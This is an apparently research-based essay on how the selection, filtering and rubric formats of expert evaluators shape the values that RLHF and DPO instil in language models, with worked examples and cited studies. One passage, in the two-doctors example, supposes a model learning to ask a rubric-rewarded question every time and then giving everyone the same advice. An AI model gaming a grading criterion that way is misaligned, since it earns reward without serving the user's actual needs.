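Without filters, a developer could not measure minority views accurately either. Suppose that everyone who reads a question prefers answer A to answer B, but 20% of contractors click at random. Half of the random clicks will go to B, giving it 10% of the votes. B would get the same share if nobody clicked at random and 10% of contractors sincerely preferred it. A developer that wants its model to reflect real disagreement must therefore remove the random answers first.

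Careless work can also weaken the training signal for a view that nearly everyone shares. If 90% of attentive doctors prefer one of two answers and a fifth of the pool clicks at random, that answer's share falls to 82%. A reward model fitted to those choices would score it 1.5 points above the alternative instead of 2.2, so training would push the assistant towards it less strongly.

Some mistakes have nothing to do with values. In some PRISM conversations, the chatbot merely repeated the user's sentence, and one participant scored such a reply 91. That score is hard to justify under any view of what makes a good conversation. A vendor loses no useful viewpoint by removing a contractor who regularly rates such replies highly, or one who approves a legal memo that cites the wrong country's law.

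Filters can also help people improve. Gustafson and colleagues trained annotators to draw boxes around people in photographs. Many at first included whatever the person was holding, such as a guitar, but their boxes became much more accurate after the researchers explained the mistake. Dropping everyone who failed at the first attempt would have excluded capable people over a misunderstanding. Feedback works well here because the correct box is not a matter of opinion, but the same feedback on a contested question would teach contractors to hide their opinions.

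Checks for self-contradiction need not cost much. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a project pays 50 cents each for 10,000 judgements, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. They suggest spacing the repeats so that people can't simply remember their earlier answers. They also suggest an "unsure" option with no penalty, so that people without an opinion don't have to invent one.

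AI-written answers are a harder problem, and checks for agreement may make it worse. A contractor who pastes each question into a chatbot may match the answer key on clear questions and give the most conventional answer to contested ones. In the invented example, this contractor would probably do better than an honest member of group B. If 20 contractors used the same chatbot, their answers would be similar, and a vendor that valued agreement might rank them among its best workers. The developer would then be paying for 20 professional opinions but getting only one model's. Because the answers may look like those of an excellent contractor, catching this takes evidence of how people worked, such as a record of their edits or a conversation in which they explain their reasoning.

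## Does the work favour experts who are comfortable with explicit criteria?

Quality checks select contractors by the answers they give. Rubric work may also favour those who are comfortable explaining their answers, because it pays people to turn professional judgement into a written list. Some experts do this happily, while others think a list leaves out most of what they know.

Comfort with explicit criteria is readiness to state one's professional judgement as written rules and to apply rules written by others. The hypothesis is that evaluation work gathers people who have more of this comfort than equally competent colleagues, and that models learn somewhat different values as a result. It rests on four premises:

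1. Equally competent experts differ in their comfort with explicit criteria.
2. The more comfortable ones are likelier to join, and vendors are likelier to keep them.
3. Comfort goes with differences in substantive judgement, so comfortable experts prefer different answers to contested items.
4. Training carries those differences into the model.

The conclusion depends on all four. The evidence for the first two is indirect, and there is almost none for the third. The fourth applies to any skew in the data, whatever its cause.

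Comfort with explicit criteria is different from agreeableness, the personality trait of being cooperative and keen to avoid conflict. A tax lawyer may enjoy drafting precise rules but argue with every reviewer who changes a word. A family doctor may find checklists crude but fill them in because someone asked her to. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that more agreeable crowdworkers matched expert labels more often, but the trait they measured is closer to the doctor's cooperativeness than to the lawyer's enjoyment of precise rules.

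The two traits should also affect the data differently. When a reviewer objects to a criterion, an agreeable contractor will tend to accept the reviewer's version, so a pool of agreeable contractors would mostly reproduce the vendor's opinions. A contractor who is comfortable with rules may instead reply with a more precise rule. Contractors like this could have strong opinions of their own, but they would mainly pass on the ones that are easy to write down.

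### What rubric writers do

Dzieza describes a production line on which some contractors write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and people further along use them to mark chatbot answers or write ideal ones. The work now includes subjects that few people have tried to reduce to rules. One job advertisement sought experts in the humour of North American teenagers who could "explain humor using clear, logical language", which many funny people can't do.

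On its *Rubrics Writer / Auditor* page, Mercor tells designers that their standards will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". Those standards first have to fit a set format. For PRBench, a test of legal and financial reasoning, Akyürek and colleagues required criteria that did not overlap but together covered every aspect of a perfect answer. Writers chose one of six levels of importance for each criterion before giving it a number, and software checked whether the criteria followed the rules.

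Some projects fix even the number of criteria. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese medical test of 2,500 cases, each with exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. They chose 30 because most cases in a pilot needed between 28 and 32. A doctor who judges an answer by its overall tone, or by how well its parts fit together, has to break that impression into separate yes-or-no criteria before it can affect the score.

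Advisor Perspectives compares this work to designing the bar exam. The comparison is apt because a good advocate may be a poor examiner. But contractors also need to cope with vague instructions. Chris, the television writer, told Dzieza that managers answered requests for guidance with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". He expected to lose the job if he judged wrongly. Someone who likes clear rules might find that harder to bear than someone used to working without them.

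### Whether experts differ in this comfort

Nobody appears to have directly measured experts' comfort with explicit criteria. There is some evidence that experts with similar training divide up a judgement differently.

For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases each wrote their own rubrics for the same ten assignments. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same assignment differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. The difference could reflect how much detail each person prefers or how much time they spent.

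*FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a system that writes rubrics for financial research. Three analysts compared its rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions, without being told which was which. The system's rubric was longer for 18 of the questions. In the 54 verdicts on those 18, the analysts preferred the system's rubric 39 times and the experts' 13 times, and called two ties.

Two of the three analysts cast all 13 votes for the experts' shorter lists, choosing them 36% of the time. The third never chose them, but did not always favour the system, splitting six to six on a set of questions where the system's rubrics were rarely the longer ones. That pattern would fit a personal liking for detailed lists, but with only three analysts it could also be a coincidence.

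These findings make the first premise plausible, but they concern the lists people write or prefer, not whether people are reluctant to write them. Someone might write an excellent rubric and hate doing it. A direct test could offer professionals the same hourly rate for writing criteria or for giving overall marks, and see which they choose. Raising the pay for the less popular task until people switched would show how strong their preference was.

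### Who joins and who stays

Labour economists have shown that the way a job pays affects who wants it. In *Performance Pay and Multidimensional Sorting* (2011), Dohmen and Falk had people solve multiplication problems in a laboratory, then choose between a fixed payment and a variable one that depended on results. Depending on the group, the variable payment was a piece rate, a tournament or a share of a team's earnings. More productive people tended to choose the variable payment, as did people more willing to take risks. Men chose it more often than women.

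An employer who introduced piece rates to attract fast workers would therefore also attract risk-takers. Something similar could happen when a vendor pays for agreement with reviewers. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project whose annotators earned a bonus for accurate video descriptions and lost it if a reviewer had to correct their work. Annotators who did well on three batches in a row could become reviewers. Newcomers typically needed six weeks to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on a test.

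This arrangement should suit people who don't mind detailed correction and expect to agree with the reviewers. But Dohmen and Falk did not study pay for agreement, and the video project did not compare the people who stayed with those who left. Most of the project's questions, such as how a camera moves, also have clearer answers than a dispute about medical values.

Time pressure may favour people who can put criteria into words quickly. Dzieza spoke to a retail expert whose target for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Chris's monitoring software prompted him to confirm he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. Such software would record a doctor as idle if she spent ten minutes working out why an answer bothered her, but not a colleague who already had a list of criteria in mind.

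The closest study of how checks affect annotators is *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), based on nine months of fieldwork in China among people who label data for AI companies. The paper calls accuracy in these workplaces performative because clients and managers partly create it by deciding what counts as accurate. An earlier conference paper, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2024), gives more detail. Its first author worked in an annotation centre for nine weeks, and the team formally interviewed 16 workers.

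Clients usually required overall accuracy above 95%. One worker, Zimo, said accuracy meant meeting the client's requirements, which were 98% for some projects and 99% for others. Reviewers and then quality inspectors checked each batch, and the client's staff could still reject it. Workers who fell short risked lower pay, suspension or unpaid retraining. Zhang and colleagues observed that people adapted their thinking to these demands and often deferred to machine output.

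This is good evidence that checks reward people for applying someone else's rules. But much of what Zhang and colleagues saw was people adapting to the work rather than unsuited people leaving it. The workers were also general annotators, who had less freedom than a lawyer who writes her own criteria.

Essay marking provides an older parallel. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers from six fields to sort 300 student essays into nine grades without common criteria. Every essay received at least five different grades. The readers fell into five groups, according to whether they put most weight on ideas, organization, style, mechanics or wording. A testing company that kept only markers who agreed with a fixed scale could easily lose people from some of these groups. The study does not show that this happens, because markers can also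 learn a scale they would not have chosen.

Some evidence counts against the second premise. People who need money may write rubrics whether or not they like the format, just as Lindsay tagged videos for a technology she hated. Most complaints in Dzieza's article are about pay, speed and surveillance, and few are about the checklists. Katya enjoyed writing rubrics and still decided to look for work in a coffee shop. If job insecurity drives out enthusiasts and reluctant people at similar rates, the pool will not become more comfortable with rules.

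Projects without rubrics can also select for articulate people. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations to write realistic work tasks for testing models from OpenAI and other companies. Applicants needed at least four years' experience and a strong record, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of them. The experts who graded the results compared whole pieces of work, but had to justify their choices in detail.

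Several kinds of indirect evidence therefore support the second premise, but direct evidence is missing. A vendor could easily collect it by measuring applicants' comfort with explicit criteria at the start, then recording who passed screening and who was still working six months later.

### Whether comfort goes with different judgements

Sorting by comfort skews the data only if comfort goes with different judgements, so the third premise matters most. A simple model shows how much depends on it. Suppose that a profession is evenly split between a cautious answer and a blunt one, and that only the half of its members who are more comfortable with explicit criteria become evaluators. Let *r* be the correlation between comfort and preference for the cautious answer. If both follow bell curves in the usual way, the share of evaluators who prefer the cautious answer is

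share = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

If the correlation is 0.1, 53% of the evaluators' choices favour the cautious answer over the blunt one, and a reward model that fitted those choices exactly would score the cautious answer 0.13 higher. If the correlation is 0.4, the share rises to 63% and the gap in scores to 0.54.

No study seems to have estimated this correlation, and even its sign is uncertain. People who like explicit rules might favour warnings and complete lists of options, which are easy to specify. They might also favour a plain verdict over a long discussion of what it depends on. The correlation could differ between law and medicine, or between two questions in the same field.

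HealthBench offers a little evidence that individual doctors matter less than one might expect. Borgohain and Mariathas found few consistently strict or lenient physicians, but identified seven with unusual grading patterns. Removing those seven physicians' votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

That result does not rule out the third premise, because comfort with rules, like caution, could change which answers a doctor marks down without changing her average. Everyone in the data had also agreed to grade answers against written criteria. If doctors who dislike criteria never joined, comparing those who did cannot show how the others would have graded.

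A proper test would have to measure doctors' preferences without a rubric, because using one could change their answers. Researchers could recruit doctors from inside and outside the pool, measure their comfort with explicit criteria, and ask them all which of two answers they prefer to each of a set of contested questions. If comfort predicted their choices after the researchers controlled for specialty and experience, the third premise would have direct support.

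### How far experts agree when they apply rubrics

Experts agree well on criteria that concern facts and less well on criteria that need interpretation. Besides the medical and legal tests, two recent finance projects report agreement among experts. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) includes an audit of AI-built financial models, and *FrontierFinance* (2026) tests whether AI systems can carry out long financial tasks on a computer.

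| Project | What the experts did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | decided whether an answer met a criterion | split on 22.5% of cases |
| ClinConsensus | two groups of physicians made 82,500 such decisions each | macro-F1 of 0.77 |
| PRBench | graded answers to 101 legal and financial tasks | macro-F1 of 0.81, kappa of 0.59 |
| One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth | labelled 460 items in financial models | 89.4%, kappa of 0.85 |
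| FrontierFinance | scored financial work against a rubric | correlation of 0.986 |
| GDPval | compared whole pieces of work, without a rubric | 70.8% |

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Macro-F1 measures how well two sets of verdicts match, averaging the score for criteria that an answer meets with the score for those it fails. Its value for a perfect match is 1.

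GDPval gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two experts picking winners at random would score 50%, so an agreement score of 70.8% still leaves much disagreement. But the tasks differ too much for the table to show whether rubrics cause agreement. Experts can agree more easily on a spreadsheet formula than on the quality of a sales presentation, with or without a rubric.

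Differences in agreement within projects are more useful. In the audit of financial models, agreement fell from 91.2% on nearly mechanical items to 82.9% on valuation, although these figures appear to compare an automated judge with the experts rather than the experts with one another. The graders in *FrontierFinance* disagreed about whether someone else could check, maintain and rely on a financial model, but rarely about numbers.

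For ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues found that agreement ranged from a macro-F1 of 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which AI model had written the answers. The answers that divided the physicians were often sensible overall but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. One doctor might credit a point that another thinks the answer only hints at.

### What happens to disputed criteria

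Projects deal with much of the disagreement before anyone grades an answer. For PRBench, an independent expert judged whether each finished criterion was valid, and agreement was 93.9%. If that rate held for all 19,356 criteria, experts disputed about 1,200 of them. But a lawyer who knew that most readers had to agree on each verdict may never have proposed her most debatable ideas, which no count would include.

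In *LexRubric*, legal experts agreed on common standards for recurring procedural requirements before writing criteria for individual questions. For *ClinConsensus*, senior clinicians audited about a fifth of the cases that had passed an earlier screening, and the team revised or removed any that failed. They looked for real faults, such as clinical errors and conflicts with guidelines, but the process could also have removed a defensible criterion that a senior clinician disliked.

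*Thomson* (2026) recommends a way to raise agreement among experts that preserves more of the original disagreement. Experts complete a full round of labelling independently, then discuss only selected cases. A developer who kept the first set of labels would know who had disagreed, even if the final data contained a single answer.

Annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish reliability, whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. Annotators who share a mistaken idea of helpfulness will produce labels that are reliable but not valid.

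One interviewee had studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Researchers struggled to decide whether to count an interrupted exchange once or several times, so they enlarged the unit of text, expecting agreement to rise. Three references to a woman wanting sex then counted as one. The interviewee knew this lost something, because hearing a claim repeatedly can affect listeners more than hearing it once.

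Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of bad or conflicting labels: annotator error, ambiguous instructions, too little information in the item, the annotator's values, and the wrong kind of annotator for the task, as when an AI system supplies what should be a human preference. Only annotator error is a failure to follow instructions, but the researchers cite a study in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay many annotators. Managers could make the same mistake about an expert who answers "it depends."

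### Two doctors

Suppose a 79-year-old man takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. He has fallen twice this month and asks a chatbot whether he should stop taking the drug. A vendor asks two experienced doctors for criteria for grading the chatbot's answer.

Dr Moreno quickly writes four criteria. Dr Ellis says the right advice depends on why the man is falling and how he feels about the risks of stroke and serious bleeding. Her first criterion is "The advice suits this particular man", worth 10 points. A reviewer rejects it because two graders could easily disagree about whether an answer meets it.

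Dr Ellis could leave the project, and her judgement would then contribute nothing. She could copy Dr Moreno's style and produce a rubric almost identical to his. Or she could turn her objection into criteria that a grader can check, like the last two below. The model has produced two answers, one that immediately gives full advice and one that gives urgent warnings and then asks questions.

| Criterion | Author | Weight | Full advice | Warnings and questions |
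|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him not to stop before speaking to the prescriber | Moreno | +8 | yes | yes |
| Explains that stopping raises his risk of a stroke | Moreno | +6 | yes | no |
| Lists signs of bleeding in the head that need emergency care | Moreno | +7 | yes | yes |
| Suggests a review of his dose and kidney function | Moreno | +4 | yes | no |
| Asks why he fell and whether he hit his head | Ellis | +6 | no | yes |
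| Asks which he fears more, a stroke or a serious bleed | Ellis | +6 | no | yes |
| **Reward with Moreno's criteria only** | | | 25/25 = 1.00 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| **Reward with all six criteria** | | | 25/37 = 0.68 | 27/37 = 0.73 |

Training on Dr Moreno's criteria alone would favour full advice, while training on all six criteria would slightly favour the answer that asks questions. The two doctors' criteria could favour different answers even if the doctors agreed on every medical fact.

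Removing one disputed criterion can reverse the ranking of the two answers, though. Suppose the vendor keeps only criteria that both doctors approve, and Dr Moreno rejects the criterion about the man's fears because he thinks a stroke is plainly the greater danger. On the five remaining criteria, the full answer scores 25/31, or 0.81, and the answer with questions scores 21/31, or 0.68.

Dr Ellis's criteria also leave out part of her judgement, because they reward the model for asking about the man's fears, whatever it does with his reply. A model could learn to ask the question every time and then give everyone the same advice. She could prevent this by writing more cases, including one where the man has already said he dreads a stroke and another where he has had a serious bleed. Each would need its own rubric, so it would take her much longer to express what she could explain to a junior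 colleague in a minute.

A preference comparison would not require this translation. Dr Ellis could choose the answer with questions, and Dr Moreno could choose the one with full advice. A reward model trained on just those two choices would not learn to score either answer higher. If Dr Ellis left, it would learn to score the full advice higher.

### The rubric may shape everyone's work in the same way

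On this view, the hypothesis is wrong about the cause. If reviewers reject every criterion that needs interpretation, Dr Ellis will produce a checklist whether she likes checklists or not, and the resulting skew would come from the required format rather than from self-selection.

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) argues that data workers' own judgement only partly guides their labels, because task instructions impose the client's view of the world. Even after writing their own rubrics, the three business-school graders found all the machine-written ones they saw acceptable or mostly acceptable, and self-selection cannot explain why a language model writes lists so similar to theirs.

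For ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and had other physicians grade the answers. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. In another part of the project, two groups of physicians graded answers by AI models and found that they met 51% and 54% of the criteria. The comparison is rough because the cases were not the same, and it does not suggest that the physicians were worse at medicine than the models. They may have given short answers and left out things they thought obvious, which a rubric would not credit.

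The format therefore probably accounts for part of any skew, and perhaps most of it. The choice of expert still matters, because experts decide which points to list and how much each is worth, as Dr Ellis's two criteria show.

If the problem is selection, a vendor could help by recruiting doctors who dislike rubrics and paying them for the extra time they need. If the problem is the format, those doctors would fill in the same form with much the same result, so the vendor would have to change the task.

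### Explicit rules often beat expert judgement

Another objection is that even if the work favours people who like rules, this need not be a problem. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas almost always did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were substantially better in only 6–16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

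One reason for this is that a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. When a sample had shown atypical cells, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Explicit rules help annotators. In an experiment in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people labelled images under either precise rules or standards, which state a general aim and leave its application to the annotator. Accuracy was 74.9% under standards and 85.6% under rules. Adding a £3 accuracy bonus to the rules raised accuracy only to 86.7%. In *FrontierFinance*, giving an AI judge a rubric raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.63. Someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for the judge that had no rubric, so the comparison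 probably overstates the rubric's benefit somewhat.

If these results carry over to rubrics, Dr Moreno's data might be better than Dr Ellis's, and a pool that favoured people like him would be an improvement. This is a strong argument for rubrics on questions of fact, but a weaker one for contested items. Meehl's comparisons needed an outcome to score each prediction against, such as whether a prisoner reoffended, and no later event will show how much weight an old man should have given to his fear of a stroke.

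Many of the formulas in this research took their weights from data on past outcomes, whereas a rubric's weights usually come from an expert's opinion. A rubric can apply that opinion, including any mistakes in it, more consistently than the expert would.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore it. Meehl also warned that experts see such exceptions too often and override good rules for poor reasons. Dr Ellis's "it depends" could reflect a real exception or a habit that makes her advice less consistent, and finding out which would require a closer look at her decisions.

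### "Asks before advising" and tacit knowledge

A rubric can reward an answer for showing restraint or asking questions. HealthBench includes criteria on whether an answer seeks missing context, and PRBench has a category for handling uncertainty. Dr Ellis managed to write two suitable criteria. If she can express her judgement in this format, the fault lies with projects that do not ask for such criteria.

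Experts disagree about some kinds of criteria more than others. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about seeking context, the highest rate of any group, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The rate was lowest for hedging, at 19.2%, so criteria about uncertainty are not always contentious. But a vendor that removed the most disputed criteria would start with those that reward a model for asking questions.

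The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a deeper reason to doubt that a rubric can capture everything when he argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how. Even when police help a witness put together a fair likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features, Polanyi noted, the witness can't explain how they match each picture to their memory.

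Like the police kit, a rubric can help an expert express more than she could have put into words unaided, and Dr Ellis's questions are an example. It works less well when an answer is wrong in a way that no single feature reveals, such as a tone that would frighten this patient but reassure another. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or require communication between people from the first version of GDPval, so it does not test many of the judgements that are hardest to write down.

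Polanyi's argument is compatible with models learning tacit judgements. An expert can choose the better of two answers without being able to explain the choice, and a reward model can learn from many such choices. If experts who are comfortable with explicit criteria do hold different values, those values should therefore have more influence as developers replace comparisons with rubrics.

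## How much of the evaluators' skew survives in the trained model?

A skew among evaluators affects users only if it changes the model's answers. Training can magnify a small skew or make a large one irrelevant. The model also favours some answers before this training begins, and developers add written rules and AI-generated feedback.

### From a pool's majority to a model's answers

Reinforcement learning balances high scores from the reward model against a penalty for drifting from the assistant's earlier version. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for a model that strikes this balance perfectly:

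π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_base(y|x) is the probability before this stage of training. The reward is r, and β sets its weight relative to staying close to the earlier model. Some papers use β for the inverse, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible answers gives the probabilities.

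Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and the base model is equally likely to give either. If a share *s* of evaluators prefer A, and the reward model fits their choices exactly, the formula reduces to

odds of A = (s / (1 − s))^β

At β = 1, the model gives A exactly as often as the evaluators choose it. Higher values exaggerate the majority.

| Evaluators who prefer A | Model gives A (β = 1) | Model gives A (β = 3) | Model gives A (β = 10) |
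|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 44% | 31% |
| 55% | 55% | 65% | 88% |
| 75% | 75% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 82% | 82% | 99% | over 99.99% |

With β = 10, a rise in support for A from 48% to 55% nearly triples the probability that the model gives A. The same rise from 75% to 82% barely changes that probability, because the model was already giving A almost every time. Selection therefore matters most where it changes which side has the majority.

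In the earlier example of cautious and outspoken doctors, an evenly mixed pool chose the cautious answer 65% of the time and a more cautious pool chose it 73% of the time. With β = 10, both pools would produce a model that gives the cautious answer more than 99% of the time, so patients wouldn't notice the difference. But if nine in ten doctors were outspoken, the pool would choose the cautious answer 45% of the time, and the model would give it only 12% of the time.

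The evaluators' skew affects the trained model most when the profession is closely divided. In the earlier model of comfort with explicit criteria, a correlation of 0.1 raised support for the cautious answer to 53%, and the trained assistant would then give that answer 78% of the time.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". If 51% of evaluators prefer one answer and training has no penalty, the best-scoring model gives that answer every time. This happens even when the reward model represents the evaluators perfectly, so measuring their opinions more accurately would not prevent it. Xiao and colleagues designed a different penalty, which rewards variety and trains the model to match the proportions of preferences in the pool. In tests on two small models, it reduced their measure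 of the mismatch by 29% and 41%.

The tipping point is at 50% only if the base model gives A and B equally often. Suppose it gives A 1% of the time. With β = 10, support for A has to reach about 61% before the trained model gives A as often as B. If support rose from 58% to 65%, the trained model would go from giving A 20% of the time to 83%, even though a majority favored A throughout.

These figures describe an ideal end point. Developers may stop training earlier, and a real model can often mention both options instead of choosing one. The value of 10 for β is also illustrative, so the table shows where selection matters more reliably than it shows how much.

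### Whose opinions tuned models resemble

The best-known evidence that human feedback changes a model's opinions comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023). The study gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's opinion polls. It then scored how closely the probabilities each model gave to the answers matched the replies of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

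| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned on human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned OpenAI model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, and closer to rich people than to poor people. It matched all four groups less well than the base model did, but the drop was smaller for liberals and rich people.

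One reason is that the model usually gave a single option a probability above 99%, while people in every group disagree among themselves. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. For example, it expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. The formula predicts this kind of exaggeration, although the survey cannot show that the formula's mechanism produced it.

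Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions best matched the output of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. Almost none of those contractors were over 65, and all nine models represented older people poorly. The researchers cautioned that they could not trace the opinions to particular contractors, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models. The evidence for a political match is weaker still, because OpenAI's survey of its contractors did not ask about politics.

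Human feedback does not always push opinions in this direction. After tuning, AI21's model stayed close to mainly moderates and people with low incomes, as the base models were. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to survey questions. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. How well they matched people overall depended mainly on the reward model. On a second dataset, the match score for all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

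### Training the same model on different people's ratings

Training copies of one model on different people's judgements is a better test of the evaluators' influence than surveying finished models, because surveys cannot separate that influence from everything else that went into training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this method with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

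The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Another AI model scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The table also includes experiments in which the researchers changed the rating scale or how they handled disagreement. A difference of 0.05 is five percentage points.

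| Change in the training data | Average effect on the trained models |
|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White instead of Black raters | emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Female instead of male raters | toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Five-point scale instead of yes or no | toxicity 0.044 lower |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | toxicity 0.084 lower |
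| Every rating instead of only unanimous ones | toxicity 0.203 lower |

This is direct evidence that differences between raters can affect a model's behavior. The effects of the raters' identity were small in absolute terms, but training on all raters' emotional awareness ratings improved the model's emotional awareness by only 0.083. Choosing liberal rather than conservative raters therefore made more than half as much difference as the training.

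How disagreement among raters was handled affected toxicity more than whether the raters were women or men. Part of the reason may be that raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so keeping only unanimous ratings would have discarded most of the data. Filtering out disagreement can thus weaken training as well as reduce a minority's share of the ratings.

It is easier to predict that a group's ratings will affect a model than to predict the direction of the effect. Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet the models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher. This may be because someone who rates every answer generously gives little guidance about which answers are better. A group's average rating may therefore be a poor guide to what a model learns from that group. Ali and colleagues studied members of the public, so their effect sizes may not carry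 over to doctors or lawyers.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used simulated annotators, so the size of their skew was known exactly. The researchers signed each chatbot answer in a pair with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. The 60 annotators' average bias was strong enough to favour one kind of name 73% of the time when the two answers were equally good. The model used both kinds of name equally often before training. After ordinary DPO training, it used the favoured kind 96% of the time, about what the two-answer formula gives with β = 3.

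Ferrara and colleagues also proved a result that applies to real pools: a model can absorb a bias that all annotators share, but it cannot reproduce how individual annotators differ from the average, because it has no information about who is judging. It is impossible to tell from votes alone whether annotators share a bias or the answers they prefer are better. If every doctor on a project overvalues reassurance, their choices look exactly as they would if reassuring answers were better. A vendor would need evidence from outside the pool to tell the difference.

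Training on one subject can also affect others, although the models in Ali and colleagues' experiments showed no significant change in the quality they had not been trained on. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that apparently harmless training data can shift a model's political answers. One of its models, Music-Right, scored in the right-wing authoritarian quarter of the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 political statements.

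A change in a model's politics after training need not mirror the politics of whoever supplied the data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other.

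### Evaluators can teach only differences that appear in the answers

A contractor who compares two equally cautious answers cannot teach a model to be more or less cautious, however strong her opinion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found this limitation in ordinary preference data. They trained Llama and Qwen models and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

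Most of the change came early, while the models were learning to imitate example answers. On immigration, one Llama model's probability of a neutral reply rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of this training. Its example answers came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5. In that collection, 72% of the relevant material was neutral. The same model became more supportive when trained on Alpaca, a collection of model-written examples in which 67% of the relevant material was supportive.

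Later training on human and AI preferences changed the models' stances much less. The researchers used two popular datasets, one of them from Anthropic's 2022 contractors. They describe the changes as minimal, although one method raised the probability of a supportive reply on climate change by 0.27. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took a similar stance and differed in style, such as tone or length.

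To test that explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised one model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only partway towards opposition, because it had already leaned towards support. A method that used a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting model barely changed the stance in either case. A weaker penalty could allow a larger change, as the formula predicts for a higher β.

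The same limit applies to rubrics. Dr Ellis's criterion about asking why the elderly man fell can affect training only if some of the model's answers include that question and others do not. If every answer gives immediate advice, they all lose the same six points, so the criterion favours none of them. A developer would first have to supply examples that include the question, or prompt the model to try different approaches.

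Models now write most of the example answers used in training, and these answers may also carry an earlier skew into a new model. WildChat shows how one model's tendency towards neutrality can pass to another. If evaluators shaped that tendency in the older model, their judgements could affect a newer one whose developer never hired them.

### Values that come from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it has tendencies before it is trained on evaluators' choices. Christian and colleagues measured these tendencies in ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible reply to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

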